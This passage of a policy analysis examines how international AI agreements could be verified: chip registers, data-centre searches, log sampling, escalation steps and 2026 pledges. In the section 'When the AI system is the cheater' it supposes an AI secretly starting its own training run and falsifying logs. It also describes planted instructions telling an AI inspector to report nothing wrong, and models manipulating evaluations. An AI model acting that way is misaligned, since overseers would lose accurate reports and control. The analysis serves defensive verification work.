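Wasil, Reed and colleagues want B to detect a violation before A gains any meaningful advantage from it (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). For a run of 10^26 operations, B would have several months to find 10,000 chips but perhaps a month to find 100,000. Baker and colleagues note that B can speed up most checks by requiring declarations more often, at a roughly proportional cost. But this does not help with a site that A never declares.

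### Counting chips and searching for buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. The supply chain is narrow enough to monitor because TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the fast memory those chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory, enter them in a register, follow them to a declared data centre and install cameras to check that they stay there.

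With a register, random checks can detect some hidden chips. If A moves a registered chip to a hidden site, the chip stays on the list, and A cannot produce it when it is selected for a check. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random chips in this way from manufacture until destruction. The checks would still miss chips that never entered the register, most of which would date from before the agreement. The first count would therefore have to be very accurate. An error of 1 per cent in a count of 20.2 million is 202,000 chips, enough to finish a run of 10^27 operations in about two months at full speed.

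B would also have to search for data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats satellite images as one layer of checking among several. Satellite images can miss small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Large data centres have distinctive cooling equipment, but a site with 1,000 chips can use the same coolers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

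Wasil and colleagues warn that electricity records may reveal only large violations, and that A could place a data centre inside a power plant or hide its heat by pumping it into a large body of water. Customs and bank records might show unusual chip purchases, unless A made its own chips or bought them through shell companies.

Large projects also need many people, any of whom might talk. Baker and colleagues count 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors listed in the papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 per cent chance that B heard of it. With 20 people, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. A could keep the group small and loyal, and AI that takes over engineering work would make this easier. Baker and colleagues suggest protecting informants by having A regularly send all relevant employees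 to an office that B secures. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so A could not tell who had talked.

Several weak methods can be strong in combination. If three methods each had an independent 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden site, B would have a 78 per cent chance of finding it. But one decision by A could defeat several methods at once. A data centre under a military base, with its own power supply and a small staff living on site, would be hard to see from space, would draw nothing from the public grid and would employ few people who might talk.

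### Smaller runs at scattered sites

Better training methods will make training runs easier to hide. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites an estimate that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 10,000 after a little over two years, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. An agreement that slowed research would give B more time. If efficiency grew by 50 per cent a year, as Rahman assumes for a strict agreement, the same drop would take almost six years.

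A developer can also spread training over many sites. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for several steps before all the sites compress and average their changes, so the chips no longer have to combine their results after every step. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, has proposed a treaty that would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman simulated a developer that kept every site within this limit, used ordinary internet connections and trained for up to two years.

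| Operations | Sites | Cost of hardware | Ordinary run that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The largest of these runs would exceed a limit of 10^26 operations but produce a model only as good as one from an ordinary run a fifth of the size. The estimate for this run is the least certain, because the largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 200 times fewer than the limit.

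MIRI's treaty would already forbid such a network, but if B discovered one site, its owner could deny any link to the others. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The paper estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. It also predicts that somebody would reveal the secret if technicians had to visit tens of thousands of sites. The smallest run in the table would avoid both registration and this risk of a leak, because each of its two sites has exactly 16 H100s and a few people could maintain them.

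A company could also split a run into smaller jobs on rented chips. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that cloud providers could probably detect this. That would help against a company acting alone, but not against a state that had ordered its cloud providers to ignore it.

Very large facilities are still hard to hide. Rahman thinks frontier-scale data centres cannot be hidden because they take up too much space and power. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but they cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000.

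*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether chips could be hidden underwater. A cable from shore could easily supply the 150 to 200 megawatts that 100,000 H100s might need, and seawater would cool them, but repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, and common repairs involve unplugging or cleaning a connector by hand. Underwater, A would have to raise a whole capsule to reach a connector, or install many spares.

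Teague and colleagues expect that B would be unlikely to detect the heat from a working underwater site unless the water was shallow and calm. Construction would be easier to notice, since perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings on land more likely than underwater sites.

### Approved models and forbidden uses

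Random checks can miss violations that take place on declared hardware and are recorded honestly. Suppose an agreement allows a certain model but forbids its use for covert propaganda. A asks the model for thousands of political posts and logs every request correctly. B re-runs a sample of the requests, and the answers all match. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls this kind of violation the hardest to defend against.

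MIRI's *Summary* notes that AI systems' abilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so a model could pass every required test, be approved, and still be capable of something dangerous.

Detecting a forbidden use requires judging what the text is for. People could not read enough of it, and A would not want them to, so the working draft proposes putting AI inspectors inside the sealed facility. The draft cites an inspector that Hausenloy and Li built from Anthropic's model Claude, which reads a record of activity and gives a verdict, its confidence and the signs it relied on. But so far this inspector has only distinguished training from inference and estimated model size, using data such as power and memory use. Neither task involves judging purpose.

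Anthropic's system Clio summarises what customers use Claude for and can reveal coordinated misuse, but Anthropic deliberately does not let Clio's findings trigger automatic penalties. Another design, *Agentic Witnessing*, limits what an inspector could leak by allowing only four answers: true, false, unsure or error.

If an inspector reads A's text, A can plant instructions in it that tell the inspector to report nothing wrong. The working draft lists resistance to such attacks as an open problem.

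Random sampling can miss a forbidden project that is split into requests that look harmless separately. If the project consists of ten requests and B opens 3 per cent of all requests, B has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing two or more of the ten. B could instead pick whole accounts or projects at random and open everything in them, which would show how the requests fit together but expose far more about each customer.

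Even someone who sees all ten requests may not be able to tell their purpose. Research on a virus might lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and the difference may depend on who asked and what they did with the answer. AI inspectors could probably identify blatant misuse and flag cases for people to examine, but an agreement that relied on them to judge intentions would lead to constant arguments.

### When the AI system is the cheater

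An AI system could also break the rules without its owner's knowledge. It might start its own training run and alter the logs, which A would then commit to in good faith. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists new threats from highly capable AI among the main difficulties of verification.

Random checks are as likely to catch cheating by A's AI system as cheating by A, as long as the system cannot predict what will be sampled or tamper with the machines that record and check its work. But the checks may not deter the system. If B finds the violation and imposes sanctions, A suffers, but the system may lose nothing it values. Even the threat of a shutdown would mean little to a system that expected A to replace it soon anyway. A and B would therefore need to detect the attempt in time to stop it, and monthly audits would usually be too slow.

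Penalties on A would still be useful because they would give A a reason to watch its own systems closely. An honest A would also want to find the cheat, so it would have less reason to resist extra checks.

Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. But MIRI warns that AI systems can misbehave badly despite such instructions, and that a determined attacker who has the model's weights can get round them. An inspector built from the same model could share its faults, so it would be safer for A and B to use different models.

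### Fault, bug or fraud?

A mismatch between a re-run and A's record does not show what caused it. The working draft mentions cosmic rays that flip a bit in memory and checking software that misjudges an unusual case, either of which would look much like a small lie.

If A blames mismatches on random memory errors, that excuse is easier to test than some others. Baker and colleagues cite studies that put the rate of these errors at one to 30 per billion hours of a device's operation. At those rates, 100,000 chips would have about one to 26 such errors a year, too few to explain a steady stream of mismatches. These figures do not include the silent errors that chips can also make in their calculations.

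A cheater would benefit if B excused a few failures without investigating them. If 1 per cent of A's records are bad and B opens 300, B has a 95 per cent chance of catching A. That chance falls to 80 per cent if B always excuses one failure, and to 35 per cent if it excuses three. B should therefore investigate every mismatch, even if it expects most to be innocent.

The pattern of failures can help B tell accidents from fraud. A faulty chip should cause errors only in jobs run on that chip, and a software bug only in jobs that used the same version. Fraud would be more likely to affect jobs that A had reason to disguise. A might run forbidden work on a chip it knew to be faulty and blame the chip for the errors, but B could ask A to replace it. If the errors continued, A would need another explanation.

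B could also mistake an innocent fault for fraud. The working draft cites the overconfident claims about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

B must also work out who is responsible, because a company might have cheated without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations on their own computers or territory, since they should notice these before a foreign verifier does. If A's government reported the company before B found the violation, that would suggest the government was not involved. If it stayed silent, B would have more reason to suspect it.

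### From a second sample to a visit

The working draft wants the two sides to agree in advance on steps that end by attributing each failure to either error or malice, but it does not specify them. Baker and colleagues outline increasingly serious responses, beginning with a request for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts. Applied to A's log, the steps might be:

| Step | What happens | Main cost to A |
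|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The facility's computers run the same record again | Very little |
| Explanation | A's engineers supply repair logs and software versions | Staff time |
| Second sample | A new draw picks more jobs from the same chips, software and period | More opened records |
| Wider opening | The facility releases more detailed results, and people may examine the data | Some secrets |
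| Visit | Inspectors examine or remove the equipment | Disruption and possible spying |
| Pause | A switches off the affected cluster during the investigation | Lost computing time |
| Referral | The governments decide on a penalty | Sanctions or the end of the agreement |

The early steps should settle most faults with little effort. The later ones could tempt B to exaggerate a fault to learn A's secrets. The second sample should therefore come from a fair draw, as the first did, and the agreement should state what evidence justifies each step. Even when a step calls for wider access, A's own employees may examine the data before any of B's people do. Baker and colleagues add that A has a reason to keep careful records, to avoid the trouble of an investigation.

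Some cases will remain unresolved. If B closed each one without consequences, A could commit a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties to deter this. Penalties might also depend on the scale of the offence. Wasil and colleagues, for example, would respond less strongly to small-scale chip smuggling than to a forbidden training run.

If A refuses to open a selected record, that record already counts as failed. Baker and colleagues suggest that B could presume a violation whenever A will not cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. B would then not have to prove what A was hiding. The penalty for refusing must be at least as heavy as the penalty for the worst thing A could be hiding, or A would do better to refuse than to open an incriminating record.

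This rule is harder to apply to a challenge inspection, in which B names a suspicious building and demands to enter at short notice. The building might be a secret military site unrelated to AI, so even an honest A might refuse entry. The agreement could give A another way to remove the suspicion, such as letting inspectors measure the building's power supply or look for cooling equipment without entering the secret rooms. If A refused every alternative too, B would have much better grounds for treating the refusal as a violation.

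### Earthquakes or explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In the early 1960s they discussed a complete ban, but instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so a doubtful case might require a visit. By 1963 the United States wanted at least seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

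A 1974 treaty between the US and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the US government said that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, because the shock waves from some of its tests were too strong. Many seismologists disagreed. The method for estimating an explosion's size relied on tests in Nevada, where the rock deep underground weakens the waves more than the rock under the main Soviet test site does. A Soviet explosion therefore looked larger than an American one of the same size. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and in 1990 they agreed on new rules for checking the limit.

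B could make the same mistake if it set its tolerance by re-running jobs on its own chips and then applied that tolerance to different chips in A's data centre.

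## How could developers and states use these tools now?

AI developers and governments made several promises about AI in the second half of 2026, but outsiders can check very few of them. Companies could make more of their promises checkable fairly quickly, because commitments and random draws don't require a treaty or new hardware. States would have to build more before they could do the same.

### What developers have promised

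According to IFP, a US think tank, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government in a letter of 28 July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The letter does not bind anyone to slow down, so outsiders have no commitment to verify.

The White House accord of September goes further. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted four commitments without dates, and in December they agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them as follows (the last column is a judgement about what each would let an outsider see):

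| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the company says it has one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The hiring, if the auditor confirms it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The whole commitment, since the roadmap is public |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Very little without the auditor's help |
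| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | That the company says it took place |

The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. How the auditors choose what to examine matters at least as much. If they drew at random from the committed records, a company could not pick only files that show no problems, and the audit would cost almost nothing extra.

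Anthropic has made the most specific promise. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

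Nobody can confirm the delay from public information. The cloud companies that rent chips to Anthropic might notice a very large run, but they could not easily tell what it was for. Rivals also have some reason for doubt. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that it is fair to ask whether companies that lead a race and want to slow it are also serving their competitive interests.

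### Six weeks without a large run

Suppose developer A promises not to start any large pretraining runs for six weeks from 1 December, and hires an auditor, B, to check. The developer first has to define "large", because its smaller experiments will continue. In this example, a run is large if it uses more than 10^25 operations during the six weeks.

Before the six weeks begin, A publishes the promise, the definition, the beacon and the program that will select the sample. It also commits to a numbered list of its chips, including rented ones. Suppose A has 500,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100. Every day at noon, A commits to a log of the previous day's jobs, showing what each chip was doing and when. For training jobs, the log includes hashes of the code, the data, and the weights before and after each job.

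A's chips provide 12 million chip-hours a day. At one o'clock each day, a beacon value selects 13 of them, for a total of 546 over the six weeks. A run of 10^25 operations takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours, or 0.55 per cent of the total for the period, so B has a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one chip-hour from the run. A frontier run using 100,000 chips would be much easier to catch, because B would have about the same chance on the first day alone.

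A then opens the job that each selected chip was running in that hour. B examines it in A's building, under a confidentiality agreement. If the job was inference, B recomputes one of the answers. If it was training, B re-runs the ten steps between two saved checkpoints. B also traces the starting weights back through earlier jobs and adds up the operations since 1 December. Otherwise, A could split a large run into several jobs that each stay under the limit.

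B would not need much hardware. For a permitted run of 10^24 operations in 10,000 steps, repeating ten steps takes about 280 chip-hours at full speed. Even if all 13 draws were of such runs, B could keep up using 150 chips, or 0.03 per cent of the number A has.

Six weeks of clean results would show that the records of A's declared chips contain no large pretraining run. B would still have to trust that the list of chips is complete, though the companies that rent chips to A could confirm their part of it. B would also have to trust that the records match what the machines did. Without network taps, A could train on some chips, log them as answering customers' questions, and present real answers from other chips as their output. B's best clue would be chips that logged fewer answers than they could have produced.

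Another gap is that the promise covers only pretraining. A could spend the six weeks training an existing model with reinforcement learning, which might improve that model a great deal, without breaking its promise.

B also couldn't tell whether A had given anything up, since A might not have been ready to start before January anyway. A could have made a cryptographic commitment to its schedule in the autumn and revealed the schedule now, but a company that planned to announce a pause could commit to a schedule it never meant to follow.

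Anthropic could begin such a scheme before it has an auditor. If it publishes a hash of each day's log that day, any later change to the log could be detected. The auditor it has agreed to hire by 31 December could then sample December's logs in January. Logs from before the first hash would be weaker evidence.

### Is the released model the one that passed?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI already let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate some of their models under voluntary arrangements, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. An executive order of June 2026 encourages developers of models with advanced cyber abilities to give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

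To show that it hadn't changed a model between the test and the release, a developer could commit to the weights, standing instructions and filters when the test begins. An auditor could later compare the released model's answers with those of the committed version. The auditor's own questions would prove little if the developer recognised the account they came from, so the auditor could instead check answers that customers chose to forward. The developer would sign every answer together with a commitment to its random seed, and the auditor would re-run 300 of the forwarded answers, chosen at random. If all 300 matched, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of the forwarded answers came from another model.

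The developer would need a new commitment for every update. The two sides would also have to agree on which updates are too small to need a new evaluation, and they could argue about that for a long time.

Organisations that write tests can use the same tools to answer complaints about bias. Suppose a laboratory has 20,000 secret questions and uses 1,000 in this year's test. If it chooses the 1,000 itself, a developer with a poor score may suspect it chose questions the developer's model was likely to fail. With a protocol such as NoCherry, the laboratory could commit to all 20,000 and use a beacon to select the 1,000. It could then open 100 of the selected questions to show that they are sound, and retire those 100 so that developers gain nothing by training on them.

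### A pause among companies

Several developers could agree to the six-week pause together and hire one auditor. Each would commit to its own log, and all would contribute to the random seed by coin flip. The auditor would tell them only which developers had passed.

Companies could also back the promise with a deposit that they would forfeit if caught breaking it. A court could enforce the forfeit. Suppose a secret six-week head start would be worth $2 billion to one company. If the company had a 95 per cent chance of being caught in time to lose the head start, a deposit of about $105 million would remove the expected gain.

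States have no such court. They can also order their own cloud providers to stay silent, guard a hidden site with soldiers and have their intelligence agencies attack the checking equipment. A company's employees can resign and talk to a journalist, usually at less risk than someone on a secret military project. An audit firm with a confidentiality agreement might therefore be enough for companies, while two rival states would probably want the taps and sealed rooms described earlier.

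The biggest obstacle for companies is competition law. US and European law forbid competitors to agree to restrict output, and a court might treat a joint decision not to train new models as such an agreement, even if the motive was safety. Companies that share their plans and capacity with rivals risk breaking the same laws. A shared auditor largely solves the information-sharing problem, because rivals see only hashes and verdicts, but the agreement to pause could still be illegal. To pause together, companies would need a law that exempts the pause or a government order that requires it. A promise from the authorities not to prosecute would help less, because private parties in the United States can also sue. Each company can still pause on its own, as Anthropic did.

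Companies also have secrets to protect from the auditor. A's log would show how A divides its chips between research and customers, and perhaps when its next model is due. One of the auditor's employees might later work for a rival. In principle, the privacy-preserving techniques that Lawfare describes could let the auditor see only a yes or no, but they are still too slow to cover frontier training in full.

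### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

US and Chinese officials discussed AI in New York on 20 September. On the American side, Bessent called the meeting successful (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive.

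The presidents met at the White House a few days later. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to create a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. It was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), although the Center for American Progress had hoped the meeting would help give control of AI time to catch up with its abilities. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing models before release.

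Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Random checks are of little use for these agreements, because none of the agreements limits what a data centre may do. The military promise would be especially hard to check, because B would have to see how A's armed forces make decisions, and no state is likely to let a rival inspect a random selection of those decisions. The incident channel might be more useful, since two states with a real agreement would need a quick way to raise a failed check.

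It is also unclear who would do the checking. Asia Society argues that in both the US and China, authority rests with officials who don't know how to test frontier models, rather than with the people who do. In the US, CAISI cannot block a model's release, and China has no body with clear power to evaluate the risks of frontier models. A US-China dialogue on AI began in Geneva in 2024 but did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to produce several limited arrangements instead of a single treaty.

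### Proposals for checking each other

On 24 November the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve Chinese and Western researchers on how the US and China might verify shared commitments. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Of the methods described earlier, audits and site visits would fit most naturally under oversight, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and network taps and sealed facilities under infrastructure. Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. They caution that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing. The involvement of Chinese researchers is significant because Cankaya had found little work on the subject in mainland China.

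The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a far more ambitious deal, Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, explains how it would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move almost all of them to licensed data centres that each side could audit. The project estimates that they could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities together.

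MIRI's proposed treaty, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would instead halt dangerous advances until development could continue safely, but let people keep using current safe applications. It too relies heavily on verification. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) prefers a more modest approach called "AI safety in parallel".

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Random sampling could be one of the independent checks, but only if the compact set limits precise enough to test.

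### Why sceptics doubt a deal

Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development dismissed Plan A because they do not believe that superintelligent AI would inevitably destroy humanity. Other critics doubt that two rivals could keep such a deal even if they wanted one.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification cannot replace trust. The parties would still have to trust each other's first declaration of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. The shared draws and separate monitoring devices described earlier reduce some of this need for trust, but they cannot show that A's list of chips was complete or that B's inspectors are not also gathering intelligence.

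A deal would also change who is ahead. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might accept Plan A partly because it is behind and an enforced tie would help it. The same reasoning gives the United States a motive to refuse. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, as AsiaOne reports, Bessent called the US lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the US government tightened China's access to advanced chips days before the Shenzhen meeting. Better cryptography would not change this motive, though fear of an accident might.

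Friedman's other objection is that verification gives neither state a reason to stay in the agreement once its leaders, its technology or the balance of power have changed. Friedman reports that AI Futures Project, which wrote *Plan A*, puts the odds that the agreement will collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. *Plan A* lists how quickly such deals decay among the questions that need more research.

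The plan does include a way to deter states from leaving. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold a switch that destroys computers the other has built since the deal began. They could also put new data centres in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without bloodshed. A state that broke the agreement would then lose much of what it hoped to gain, even without a court or sanctions. But the switch would also be a weapon, and in a crisis over something else, each side might fear that the other would use it first, or that hackers would.

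Wagman, who used to chair a group at the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, accepts that the two countries will not trust each other. She suggests that they agree in advance on warning signs that would make both of them slow down. Possible signs include AI doing more of the research on AI, models that try to manipulate their evaluations, and unusual growth in computing. She considers perfect verification impossible, so she aims to deter cheating. Of these signs, growth in computing is the easiest to check by sampling, because it appears in the list of chips and the total chip-hours. A random sample of job records would be much less useful for judging how far AI had taken over research.

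### Pilots, cost and time

Amodo, one of two companies testing equipment, is building a pilot that records the traffic of one rack of Nvidia H200 chips with network taps. The pilot re-runs the model's answers and scores the differences with DiFR, the method described earlier. Amodo is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and ways to wipe memory.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat it. The red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its findings, including negative ones. Its attacks can show how often a check detects a deliberate forgery, which tests on honest runs cannot. Amodo describes both projects as under way and gives no results for either.

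Existing tools may still fall far short of what is needed. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says that checks on inference would need at least one of three things to slow secret training substantially: proof that accounts for more than 95 per cent of a cluster's computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or re-runs that leave less than 0.01 per cent of the capacity for hidden messages. The author knows of no prototype that achieves any of them. Rinberg and colleagues' limit of 0.5 per cent, if measured in the same way, is 50 times too high.

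Published estimates of cost and time are still rough:

| Task | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the network gateway | A few months for a small team | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Prepare Plan A's monitoring technology | One to two years | Astral Codex Ten |
| Verify rules on AI in data centres | A few years, with serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Build the first hardware for Plan A | Single-digit billions of dollars | *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* |
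| Equip each new data centre | 0.1 to 1 per cent of its cost | *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* |

The costs look plausible. They are close to Cankaya's separate estimate for network taps, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that engineers could in principle add to existing data centres using off-the-shelf parts.

The time estimates are harder to believe, because they assume an effort that has hardly begun. Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of talent and money. According to Friedman, Plan A's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection, leaks and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. An emergency programme with government money might need only one to two years, but at the present pace the work would probably take much longer.

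American and Chinese engineers could run a joint trial before their governments agree on any limit. IFP recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A trial could use one rack in each country and a model whose weights are already public, so neither side would reveal a valuable secret. Each team would commit to its records, open a random sample and then try to cheat.

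The trial would also give each side measurements of the other's chips, which it needs to set fair tolerances. AsiaOne reports that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China builds up its own chip industry, so testing only Nvidia's chips would not be enough.
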